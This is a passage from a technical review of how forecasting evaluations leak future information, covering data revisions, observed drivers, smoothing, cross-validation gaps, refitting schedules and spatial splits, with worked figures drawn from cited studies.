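|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts | 20% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| AI system's score divided by the CDC's | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

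The system and the CDC's forecasts performed equally well where the data barely changed. Nine cases out of 1,430 produced a fifth of the total gain, and in those the CDC's forecasts had relied on provisional figures that turned out to be badly wrong. Rerunning the system on archived vintages would be a more direct test, but it is hard to see what else besides access to the revised data would produce this pattern. The method may well be good, since a revised version competed live in 2025–26 and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered.

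McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, ran the same models on final data and on the data available at the time. They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions in the second half of 2020, adding one extra signal at a time to a model based on past cases. Final data made the results look up to 10% better. One signal, based on insurance claims, was among the most useful with final data but added almost nothing with the data available at the time. A similar claims signal from a different source had smaller revisions and remained useful.

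The first US estimates of flu-like illness can change by up to 25% in either direction, over as long as 40 weeks, according to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that early estimates tend to be too low at the start of a season and too high near its end. A live forecaster who does not correct for this will at first predict a peak that is too low and too late, and later an epidemic that lasts too long.

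Some data are revised much less. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that real-time estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions in New Zealand were mostly higher than the end-of-season ones, but flu figures changed little. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) found that a system for tracking current US flu activity was essentially as accurate when trained on data as first published as when trained on final data, although the test used final values for off-season weeks with no archived figures.

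Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used eight models to forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They ran each model on vintages, the data as published at the time, and again on the final revised data, then scored both sets of forecasts against the final figures. The differences in accuracy were small and not statistically significant at the 5% level. This is unsurprising, because revisions to consumer price inflation have a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

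One of their models, a random forest, relied on very different inputs in the two runs. With final data, its most important predictor was inflation in the PCE index, the Federal Reserve's preferred price measure. With vintages, that predictor had about a twentieth of the weight. Agyekum and Obese attribute this to hindsight, but their data suggest another cause, because they report implausibly large revisions to PCE inflation, of up to 11 percentage points. Statisticians occasionally reset the PCE index to a new base year, and a growth rate calculated from values on two different bases would jump by amounts like these. If such jumps got into the vintage inputs, the low weight was appropriate because the series was damaged.

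Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, found that the ranking of models for the United States and the euro area depended on whether they were tested on vintages (the data as published at the time) or on truncated final data. Accurate forecasts were also substantially harder to make from vintages, partly because the data were later revised and partly because some of the latest figures were not yet out. These problems were worse for the euro area, where statistics take longer to appear.

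Using vintages doesn't fully solve the problem, because each vintage mixes old, revised values with new, provisional ones, so a model is trained on clean data but has to forecast from noisy data. Suppose provisional figures contain independent noise with a quarter of the variance of the true series. The best coefficient on a provisional figure is then 0.8 times the best coefficient on a final one, so a model trained on final figures responds too strongly to the latest data. One remedy is to train on past figures at the same stage of revision as those used to make the forecast. Another is to predict the final values first, as *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) does for COVID-19, dengue and flu data.

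The evaluator also has to decide which version of the data counts as the outcome. *MACROCAST* (2026) uses the figures published about six months after the target date, which avoids both the noisy first release and redefinitions made years later.

This requires an archive of past data versions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps one for US economic data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes another, which stores each value with the date of the event and the date of publication. Many data providers overwrite their old figures, and a live test may then be the only way to avoid using revised data. Final data are suitable for some questions, and *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* uses them deliberately to see how its models would perform in an idealised setting.

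### Drivers that would have to be forecast too

A model of river flow needs rainfall as an input, and a model of electricity demand needs temperature. In a hindcast, the observed values for the forecast period are in the same file as the other data, so they are easy to use. A live forecaster would have to predict them first.

If temperature explains a fraction $R$ of the variance in demand and the rest is unpredictable, the skill score against climatology with observed temperatures is $R$ at every lead. With the best available temperature forecast, the score is $R$ times the skill of that forecast. The table uses $R = 0.8$ and assumes temperature follows the autoregressive series used earlier, with $a = 0.9$ per day.

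| Lead (days) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with observed temperature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skill with the best temperature forecast | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Skill if temperature stays at today's value | 0.64 | 0.14 | −0.24 | −0.61 |

Skill that doesn't fall with lead time is a good sign that a hindcast contains observed drivers.

*AI reconstruction of European weather from the Euro-Atlantic regimes* (2025) presents a model that turns seven indices of the large-scale circulation into monthly temperature and rainfall over Europe. For a forecasting test, the researchers took the indices from SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal forecasting system. The model's forecasts were typically at least as good as SEAS5's own temperature and rainfall forecasts, but both often had skill close to or below zero against the average of the test period. That baseline is slightly unfair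 because a live forecast couldn't know the average in advance, but the model clearly couldn't make up for weak forecasts of the indices.

A hindcast can match live conditions by giving the model archived forecasts of the driver, as issued at each forecast origin. This is unnecessary for future inputs that can be computed ahead of time, such as those GraphCast receives for the next step: the time of day, the time of year and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. Observed drivers are also the right choice for testing only the model's response to them, as in oceanographers' wave hindcasts.

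### Scaling and smoothing the whole series

Analysts often smooth a noisy series before modelling it. A centred seven-day average replaces each value with the mean of the days from three before to three after, so the smoothed value for today contains the next three days. Let $x_t$ be pure random noise and $s_t$ its centred average. Subtracting two successive averages cancels all but two of the terms:

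$$s_{t-2} - s_{t-3} = \frac{x_{t+1} - x_{t-6}}{7} .$$

If the model receives both the raw and the smoothed series, its inputs on day $t$ include every term here except $x_{t+1}$. An ordinary linear regression can therefore predict the noise perfectly for the next three days. If the model receives only the latest smoothed value, its skill is 1/7, or 0.14, at leads of one to three days and zero from the fourth. Separating a series into trend, seasonal and remainder components has the same effect if the trend at the forecast origin depends on later values.

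A trailing average uses only past days, so it doesn't leak later values into the hindcast. McDonald and colleagues used one for their case rates. However, a seven-day trailing average lags the series by three days.

Scaling can also leak information about the future, though less obviously. Subtracting the mean of the whole series makes the values sum to zero, so the average of the second half is exactly the negative of the first half's average. A model trained on the first half of a single series has little chance to learn this rule, but a model trained on thousands of series scaled this way could. GraphCast's developers used only the training data to estimate the constants that standardise its training targets, and Pfarrhofer standardised and seasonally adjusted each vintage separately.

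Sometimes the data provider has already done the preprocessing. Agyekum and Obese note that revisions to the US unemployment rate mostly come from annual updates to its seasonal adjustment. A forecaster who downloads today's adjusted series gets past values that were adjusted using data from later years, even if every step after the download uses no future data.

An evaluator can check a hindcast for later information by deleting every value dated after the forecast origin, rerunning the whole procedure from the raw data and seeing whether the forecast changes. This catches centred smoothing, scaling based on the whole series, bias correction fitted to later data, and observed drivers from after the origin. It can't catch look-ahead in a reanalysis or revisions to published figures, because those put later information into values dated before the origin.

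## Splitting a time series into training and test periods

Deleting all data after a forecast origin fairly tests a single forecast. Scoring a model takes many forecasts, so the evaluator must choose a set of origins and decide which data the model may learn from at each one. Researchers still disagree about whether those data must all come from before the origin.

Most statistical and machine-learning models need the series as a table with one row for each origin $s$. The inputs in that row are the latest $L$ values, from $x_{s-L+1}$ to $x_s$, and the outcome is $x_{s+h}$, the value at lead $h$. A splitting scheme assigns rows to training or testing.

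### Six ways to divide the rows

1. *Holdout at the end.* Put the rows in date order, train on the first 70% or so, and test on the rest.
2. *Rolling origin with an expanding window.* Choose a first origin. Train on every row whose outcome has already happened, make the forecast and record the error. Move the origin forward, add the rows whose outcomes have since arrived, and repeat to the end of the record. Average the errors.
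3. *Rolling origin with a sliding window.* Do the same, but drop the oldest rows at each move so that the training period keeps a constant length.
4. *Random k-fold cross-validation.* Shuffle the rows and deal them into $k$ equal folds, often ten. Train on all but one fold and test on the one left out. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average.
5. *Blocked k-fold cross-validation.* Skip the shuffle and cut the ordered rows into $k$ contiguous blocks, which serve as the folds.
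6. *Blocked k-fold with gaps.* Use the same blocks, but delete the training rows that lie close to the test block on either side.

Holdout and rolling-origin schemes train only on data from before the test rows, while cross-validation trains on data from both before and after them. However, cross-validation tests every row once and trains each model on most of the record, which matters when the record is short.

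Blocked cross-validation with gaps has several names. In 2000, Jeffrey Racine proposed *hv-block* cross-validation, which deletes $h$ rows on each side of a test block of $2v+1$ rows. Here $h$ is the width of the gap, not the lead. The test block moves forward one row at a time, so ten years of daily data would need almost 3,650 fits, and most people use $k$ blocks instead. In finance, *purging* means deleting training rows whose outcomes overlap the test period, and an *embargo* means also deleting rows just after the test period.

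Random folds can inflate measured skill because neighbouring rows have outcomes that are adjacent in time. With ten folds, a test row with the outcome $x_{t+h}$ has both neighbouring outcomes, $x_{t+h-1}$ and $x_{t+h+1}$, in the training data 81% of the time. In the autoregressive series with $a = 0.9$, a model that could look up both values would have a skill score of 0.90 against climatology at every lead, while the best forecast using only data up to time $t$ scores 0.015 at lead 20. A linear regression with five coefficients cannot look up these values, but a decision tree with the date among its inputs can, and a large neural network may be able to without the date, since adjacent rows have almost identical inputs.

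### How wide the gap has to be

Suppose the test block contains the origins from $t_0$ to $t_1$. A training row from before the block, with origin $s$, contains the outcome at $s+h$, so a forecaster at $t_0$ could have used it only if $s+h \le t_0$. The last usable row therefore has origin $t_0-h$, and the evaluator must drop the $h-1$ rows between it and the block.

For rows after the test block, the problem is that their inputs can include test outcomes. The last test outcome falls at $t_1+h$, and the earliest input of a row with origin $s$ is $x_{s-L+1}$. The row is free of test outcomes only if $s-L+1 > t_1+h$, which means dropping the first $h+L-1$ rows after the block.

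| Lead $h$ | Past inputs $L$ | Rows to drop before the block | Rows to drop after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 30 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 90 | 365 | 89 | 454 |

Here $L$ is the furthest back that any input reaches, so a single column with a 365-day average makes $L$ 365 days. If a model predicts many leads at once, $h$ is the longest of them. If data arrive $d$ steps late, the gap before the test block grows by $d$. Rolling-origin and holdout tests need only this gap because they have no training rows after the test block.

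One-step forecasts need no gap between the training rows and the first test row, which is why so much code leaves none. If the lead is changed to seven, the same code trains on six rows whose outcomes fall after the test origin. The latest of those outcomes, $x_{t_0+6}$, is one step away from the value to be predicted. In the autoregressive series, knowing it would raise the best possible skill from 0.23 to 0.81. In a rolling-origin test that refits the model at every step, each forecast has this advantage. In a single holdout only the first few do, because the origin soon moves past the leaked outcomes.

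These gaps are a minimum, because rows on either side of a gap can still be correlated even though they share no values. The gaps can also remove a substantial part of the training data. Splitting 240 months of data into ten blocks leaves 216 months for training, and the gaps needed to forecast a year ahead from two years of inputs remove 46 of those, or 21%.

Gaps don't work with random folds because they remove almost all the training rows. When $h=7$ and $L=30$, a training row can be kept only if none of 42 particular neighbours is in the test fold. With ten folds, about 1.2% of the rows would meet this condition.

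*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) examines this problem in LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step. It compares splitting the raw series before building the input–outcome rows with building the rows first, which causes leakage. The effect on root-mean-square error under ten-fold cross-validation reached 20.5% in the worst of many configurations, at the longer lag steps. Longer input windows reduced the effect, although by the formula they need a wider gap. Both can be true because the formula counts the rows that share a value with the test outcomes, not how much a network gains from them.

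*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) prevents overlap between training, validation and test rows in sensor records from machines that ran until they failed. The researchers cut each raw record into contiguous chunks, assigned whole chunks to training, validation or testing, and only then built rows inside each chunk, so no row crosses a boundary. Each chunk loses $h+L-1$ rows, which is more than necessary before a test chunk, because a live forecaster could use the last training values as inputs. The split can still test interpolation instead of forecasting. If a training chunk comes from later in the same machine's life than the test chunk, the model can interpolate the wear between two known states.

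### Is ordinary cross-validation valid for time series?

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation, even when the rows are shuffled, is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. These models use only past values of the series as inputs. If a model includes enough of them, the only part of each outcome they leave unexplained is that step's random shock, and the shocks in the training rows carry no information about the shock in the test row. In simulated stationary series of 200 values, cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a holdout at the end of the series, provided the model was correctly specified.

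Leave-one-out cross-validation can underestimate forecast error when a model's errors are correlated over time. Take the series with $a = 0.9$, 200 observations, and a poor model that always predicts the average of its training data. In units of the series' variance, the model's expected squared error for the next value after the record is 1.00. Leaving out one observation at a time gives 0.92, because each omitted value resembles its neighbours, which pull the average towards it. R Documentation's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* describes a function that runs a Ljung–Box test, which checks whether a model's errors are correlated over time, and advises against using the cross-validated score if the test is significant.

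The condition also fails at longer leads, because even a perfect direct model for lead 7 makes errors that share up to six shocks with those from neighbouring origins. The theorem therefore supports cross-validation for one-step forecasts but not for direct seven-step forecasts.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, argues that some bias generally remains even when the errors are well behaved. Write each observation as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_i$ the shock. Leave out observation $i$, fit the model to the others and call its prediction $m_i$. Then

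$$(y_i-m_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + (\mu_i-m_i)^2 + 2\,\varepsilon_i(\mu_i-m_i) .$$

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is what the evaluator wants to compare. The third averages to zero only if $m_i$ is uncorrelated with $\varepsilon_i$. In a first-order autoregressive series the two are generally correlated, because $\varepsilon_i$ is part of $y_i$, and $y_i$ is an input in the next training row. The estimated coefficient therefore depends slightly on $\varepsilon_i$. The exception is the final observation, whose training data all come earlier.

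The bias can differ between candidate models, so it can change which one scores best. But it disappears as the sample grows. Lusompa recommends block methods to anyone worried about it.

The argument is correct, but the counterexample shows only that the bias is not zero. The bias is easy to bound when the model is the true one. To a first approximation, the error in the estimated coefficient is an average of products $y_{j-1}\varepsilon_j$. Each of these is uncorrelated with $y_{i-1}\varepsilon_i$, because the later of the two shocks has mean zero given everything before it. The remaining bias is of order $1/T^2$ for $T$ observations, while the estimation error that cross-validation tries to measure is about $\sigma^2/T$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. The bias could matter for a short, very persistent series, but probably not for most others. This bound does not hold for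 a model that leaves out a relevant lag, but the Ljung–Box test should give a warning in that case.

Both papers work with series whose behaviour stays the same throughout, which is probably the bigger assumption.

### When the series changes over time

A series is *stationary* if its mean, variance and correlations don't change over time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, used 62 real series to test how much stationarity matters. Most had a few thousand half-hourly, hourly or daily values. They used eleven schemes to estimate a model's one-step error from the first 70% of each series, then retrained the model on all of that 70% and measured its actual error on the last 30%. The best scheme was the one whose estimate came closest to the actual error.

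A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. Random cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary series but was among the worst methods on the non-stationary ones, where a holdout at the end and a *repeated holdout* did best. Repeated holdout is a rolling-origin test that picks ten origins at random, trains on the 60% of the record before each one and tests on the 10% after it.

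The researchers later enlarged the collection to 174 series, 97 of them stationary. The results for stationary series reversed, with blocked cross-validation the best scheme and random cross-validation one of the worst. On the 77 non-stationary series, repeated holdout still ranked first, followed by the blocked schemes, with random cross-validation last. The advantage of using several time-ordered tests on non-stationary series therefore seems reliable, while random cross-validation's good results on the original 31 stationary series may have been due to chance.

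In the larger collection, an expanding-window test gave worse estimates with an empty block between the training and test periods than without one. This is consistent with the gap formula, which gives a gap of zero for one-step forecasts. The empty block only removed the most recent data from training.

Real series differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes a validation scheme fail. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, simulated series with one controlled change at a time, using 1,000 series of 10,000 values for each setting. He used eight schemes, including random and blocked ten-fold cross-validation, to estimate a model's one-step error from the first 80% of each series, then compared the estimates with the error on the last 20%. The table gives the typical gap between the two for a linear model, calculated as the square root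 of his mean squared errors and expressed in percentage points of the variance that the model leaves unexplained.

| How the series behaves | Random folds | Blocked folds | Expanding window | Last 10% held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Autoregressive coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients wander at random | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
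| Coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Mean wanders at random | 15.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

Cross-validation has a tiny advantage on stationary series here but a large disadvantage when the coefficients wander. A random forest and a small neural network gave much the same pattern. Series that change in cycles are the exception, because old data become relevant again when the cycle repeats.

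Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a first-order autoregressive model. Leaving out a small correction for changes within the training period, a model trained on $n$ rows from a time when the coefficient was $\varphi_{\text{train}}$ and tested when it is $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ loses about

$$(\varphi_{\text{test}}-\varphi_{\text{train}})^2 + \frac{1-\varphi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}$$

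of the explained variance. The first term is the cost of old data and the second is the cost of having few data. With a coefficient of 0.6 and 2,000 rows, a change of only 0.018 makes the two equal. More rows shrink the second term but not the first, so long records favour schemes that train and test on nearby periods. In the simulations with steadily shrinking coefficients, blocked cross-validation was the best scheme below about 2,000 values and the time-ordered schemes were better above that. The speed of change mattered in a similar way. At 10,000 values, cross-validation fell clearly behind once the coefficients shrank by more than about 6% over the record, and beyond 18% it was best to hold out only the last block.

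When the coefficients shrank steadily, every splitting scheme underestimated the future error, because the series became less predictable after the training data ended and no split of past data can reveal that.

Leaving a gap between each test block and the training data made almost no difference in any of these simulations. The gap was five rows, as the formula gives for one-step forecasts from five past values. Each test block had 800 rows, so few of them were near an edge. A thirty-step forecast from the same inputs would need a gap of 29 rows before the block and 34 after it, but neither the simulations nor the work on real series tested forecasts more than one step ahead.

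Schnaubelt also used daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. The models had to predict which shares would beat the median on a given day, a task on which accuracy is typically about 54%, four points better than guessing. With a random forest, random cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points, a sizeable part of that four-point advantage. The best scheme, which moved the forecast origin forward and scored every later observation each time, understated the error by 0.17 points.

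A scheme that underestimates every model's error by 5% still ranks the models correctly. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) used ten schemes to choose among 50 models on 3,111 series, for one-step forecasts. The schemes found the best model only 7–10% of the time, against 2% for a random pick. But the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28–0.58% above that of the best one, presumably because many of the models were about equally accurate. The gap was larger on short series. The choice of scheme therefore matters less for picking a good model than for estimating its error.

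### How often to refit the model

A rolling-origin test also needs a refitting schedule. Ten years of daily origins require about 3,650 fits if the model is refitted daily, 120 if monthly and ten if yearly. Whatever the schedule, the model should receive the latest observations as inputs at every origin, because a live forecaster would have them.

The refitting schedule in the test should match the one planned for live use. With a single holdout, the model is never refitted, so the last forecasts in a two-year test period come from a model that is two years old. If the series is changing, a single holdout understates the skill of a model that will be refitted every month in live use, and testing with daily refits overstates the skill of a model that will run unchanged for a year.

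Frequent refitting may bring little benefit for *global* models, which learn from many series at once. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares continuous, periodic and no retraining for ten such models. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), also examines stability, meaning how little the forecasts change from one update to the next. Less frequent retraining did not harm stability and sometimes improved it, and global models often kept their accuracy over a wide range of schedules. Models fitted to a single series had a harder trade-off between accuracy and stability. An evaluator can therefore often refit a global model every few months without distorting the test much, although a sudden change in the data, such as a new pricing policy, would be a reason to check whether this still holds.

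### Tuning within each origin

Most models have settings to choose, such as the number of past inputs or the size of a network. If the evaluator tries many settings on the test period and reports the best score, that score overstates the model's skill. For example, if 50 settings are equally accurate and chance makes their measured errors scatter independently by 1%, the best will look about 2.2% better than it is. The bias is smaller when the scores rise and fall together, as they tend to when all the settings are tested on the same data. Ahnaf and Sarkar chose the input length of their drought network on the test years, so their evaluation has this weakness.

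The remedy is to repeat the choice at every origin, using only data that a live forecaster would have had. For an origin $t$ and a lead $h$:

1. Take the rows with origins up to $t-h$, whose outcomes have all happened by $t$.
2. Set aside the most recent of these as a validation block, beginning at origin $v$.
3. Train each candidate setting on the rows with origins up to $v-h$ and score it on the validation block.
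4. Retrain the best setting on all the rows up to $t-h$ and forecast $x_{t+h}$.
5. Move to the next origin and start again.

A gap is needed both before the validation block and before the forecast, and the first is easier to forget. Without it, the validation scores favour settings that exploit the overlap between training and validation data, such as a tree deep enough to memorise single rows. The final forecast is still free of leakage, but it comes from a badly chosen model. Neural networks also need the first gap when they use *early stopping*, which ends training when the validation error stops falling.

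Retuning at each of 120 monthly origins with 50 candidate settings takes 6,000 validation fits and 120 final fits. Tuning once, on data from before the first test origin, and then keeping the settings fixed takes less computation. This still keeps test data out of the tuning, but the score may be slightly pessimistic because a live forecaster could retune. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares lost little accuracy when they picked the wrong model, so the pessimism should usually be small.

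## Splitting data that vary in both space and time

Many forecasting datasets cover multiple places as well as multiple dates. A model trained on one can copy from a nearby place as easily as from a nearby hour, so splitting each record by date does not always prevent leakage.

### Distance as the counterpart of lead time

*Spatial autocorrelation* is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Analysts measure it with a variogram, which plots the difference between pairs of observations against the distance between them. The curve levels off at a distance called the range. Pairs of observations farther apart than the range are no more alike than randomly chosen pairs.

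Skill falls with distance from the training data much as it falls with lead time. If the correlation between two places $d$ kilometres apart is $e^{-d/\ell}$, the best prediction from a single reading at that distance has a skill score of $e^{-2d/\ell}$ against the regional average. This has the same form as the score $a^{2h}$ for the autoregressive series, with distance in place of lead time. If $\ell$ is 50 km, the score is 0.82 at 5 km, 0.37 at 25 km and 0.02 at 100 km.

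A forecaster has data only from before the forecast origin, but someone mapping pollution between monitors can use readings from all sides. Copying a neighbouring monitor's reading is therefore a fair way to make a map, but in a forecasting test it is leakage if the reading comes from the hour being forecast.

### Four ways to split air-quality data

Suppose a network of monitors records fine-particle pollution every day, and each reading is the sum of three independent parts. Lasting differences between stations, caused for example by a busy road nearby, make up 30% of the variance. Regional conditions that affect every station alike make up 50% and follow an autoregressive series with $a = 0.8$ per day. The other 20% is local and unpredictable. With many stations and days, the best possible skill scores relative to the overall average are as follows.

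| Split | Data held out | Practical task | Best skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered readings | Filling gaps in existing records | 0.80 |
| Leave out places | Every reading from some stations | Mapping places without a monitor | 0.50 |
| Leave out periods | All stations after a cut-off date | Forecasting at existing stations | 0.62 one day ahead, 0.35 five days ahead |
| Leave out both | Some stations, after the cut-off, with no earlier data from them in training | Forecasting at places without a monitor | 0.32 one day ahead, 0.05 five days ahead |

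With a random split, a station's other readings show its usual level, and other stations' readings from the same day show the regional conditions, so only the local 20% stays unknown. A score of 0.80 is accurate for estimating the missing readings of a monitor that failed for a day, but it would be far too high for a five-day forecast at a new site.

Real models also use predictors such as wind and traffic, so the losses vary. In *PM2.5 Concentration Prediction*, a model of readings from low-cost sensors explained 93% of the variance when the researchers left out whole sampling points, but only 50% when they left out hours. The campaign lasted five days, which gave the model very little data on how pollution changes over time. The test also used five folds, so the training data included hours later than most of the held-out ones, and even the 50% is not a forecast score.

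A new place can be easier to predict if other places resemble it. *Ground-Level Near Real-Time Modeling for PM2.5 Pollution Prediction* (2026) reports that a US model explained 73% of the variance at monitors in Utah when its training data included the state and 67% when the state was left out. The researchers chose Utah for its sparse data and difficult terrain, but they didn't repeat the test on other states.

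### How much random splits overstate skill

In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, because nobody knows a model's true error at every unsampled place in real data. The abundance of an imaginary species depended on four environmental variables, all spatially autocorrelated. They trained a random forest on each landscape and treated its average error on the other 99 as the true error.

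Random splits underestimated the model's error. Holding out square blocks of cells gave much more accurate estimates, as did a *buffered* test, which holds out one cell and removes every training cell within a set radius. The model's errors were correlated over about 10 cells. A buffer of that width was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger, presumably because cells near the edge of a block are still next to training cells.

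The same problem arises when observations cluster by individual. Roberts and colleagues modelled the habitat choices of 43 elk tracked by satellite. Its measured skill was outstanding when they split the position records at random, but notably lower when they held out whole animals.

In a third case, a model of the Douglas-fir's range in western North America, errors were uncorrelated beyond about 220 km, but accuracy kept falling at much greater distances. The researchers suspect that the relationships in the model change from region to region, for example because local populations adapt. Testing just beyond the range of autocorrelation would therefore not show how well the model performs 1,000 km away. They suggest repeating the test with increasingly large blocks until performance drops below a useful level. They call that limit a forecast horizon, a term borrowed from forecasting in time.

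Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the effect can be with real data. They used forest inventories from central Africa, covering 11.8 million trees, to estimate biomass, the weight of living vegetation per hectare. After filtering, 28,225 squares of 1 km by 1 km remained. They used a random forest to predict biomass from 9 satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

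| Test | Variance explained | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 53% | 56.5 |
| Spatial, 44 clusters up to 150 km across | 14% | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

The skill score in the spatial test, calculated from the squared errors, is about 0.11. Ploton and colleagues also ran a buffered test with radii from 0 to 150 km. The model explained 50% of the variance with no buffer, about 15% at 50 km and almost none beyond 100 km. Biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 km.

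A second random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance, so the satellite and climate variables were adding little beyond location. A model trained to predict the coordinates from those variables was typically off by only about 25 km. A model can therefore still copy the values of neighbouring squares when the coordinates are left out of its inputs.

### When a spatial test is too hard

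Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that a map's accuracy is its average error over the whole mapped area, including the many places close to a training point. Testing only at points far from the training data does not measure this accuracy, and it may also force the model to predict for environments missing from its training data.

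To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 km by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 training points, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared the error estimated by each method with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points lay on a regular grid or were scattered at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Spatial folds were too pessimistic in all three cases, and a buffered test with a radius of 350 km was severely pessimistic.

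The distance to the nearest training point explains most of this. With 500 points scattered at random over that area, the average map square is about 28 km from the nearest one. Ten-fold random cross-validation trains on 450 points, so a test point is on average about 29 km from the nearest training point, almost the same distance as for the map. In the buffered test, the nearest training point is at least 350 km away.

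The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The central African inventories came from logging concessions, in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for this kind of layout. The accuracy of the whole map depends on how many of its squares lie near the data, so neither 53% nor 14% measures it. The curve of skill against distance is more informative than either figure, just as a curve of skill against lead time is more informative than one average. Ploton and colleagues also avoided part of the later criticism, because their buffered test discarded points whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data.

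Wadoux and colleagues recommend *probability sampling*, in which every location has a known chance of being selected for new test measurements. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy regardless of spatial autocorrelation, but it is often too expensive, and forecasters can't sample a period that hasn't happened yet.

*Nearest-neighbour distance matching* is a compromise that Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to ordinary folds:

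1. For every location to be mapped, find the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Do the same for the training points among themselves. If they are no more clustered than the locations to be mapped, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters, trying many cluster sizes, and merge the clusters into folds.
4. For each candidate set of folds, find the distance from every test point to the nearest point left in training.
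5. Keep the folds whose distances best match those from step 1, measured by the area between the two cumulative distributions.

In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, distance matching gave reasonably reliable error estimates for regular, random and clustered samples, and closer matches gave better estimates. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with two more sampling patterns. Distance matching was reliable except when all the training points came from a different region than the one being mapped. In that case every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, because the data held no examples of the new conditions. They recommend reporting accuracy only for the *area of applicability*, the places where predictor values resemble those in the training data.

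The same principle holds in time, so the test should use the lead times at which people will use the forecast. A test of forecasts for new places has to match both the distances and the lead times of the intended use.

### Shocks that many places share

A heatwave or storm affects many places at once. If a model's training data include a storm at one station, they contain information about the same day at nearby stations, even if the evaluator has kept those stations out of the training data.

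*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with daily rainfall from 35 stations in Bangladesh between 1948 and 2014. The models predicted whether at least 1 mm would fall the next day. The random split put 80% of the 618,650 station-days into training. In the split by time, the models trained on data up to 1999 and predicted 2005–2014. The hardest test used the same later years, but only at stations left out of training.

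The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen wet day above a randomly chosen dry one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Forecast | Random split | Later years | Later years, new stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Random forest, recent rainfall added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

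On the random split, the model whose only inputs were the station and the date had the highest score in the table. For any test day, about 80% of the other stations' readings were in the training data, so the trees could learn that a particular day had been wet. That doesn't help predict future days, and in later years the model did worse than climatology.

The random split nearly doubled the apparent advantage of the model with recent rainfall over climatology. Its lead was 0.036 under the random split but only 0.020 when tested on the later years. The model's own score fell by only 0.004, but the later years were easier for climatology too. The effect on rankings varies by study. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), spatial folds lowered the scores of every air-quality model but left the comparison between them much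 the same.

To measure the effect of shared weather, Alve and colleagues then gave a model the average rainfall at all other stations *on the day being forecast*. The variance it explained in later years rose from 8% to 37%. A forecaster can legitimately use the other stations' rainfall on the day the forecast is made, but this helped much less, raising the Brier skill score against climatology from 0.091 to 0.131.

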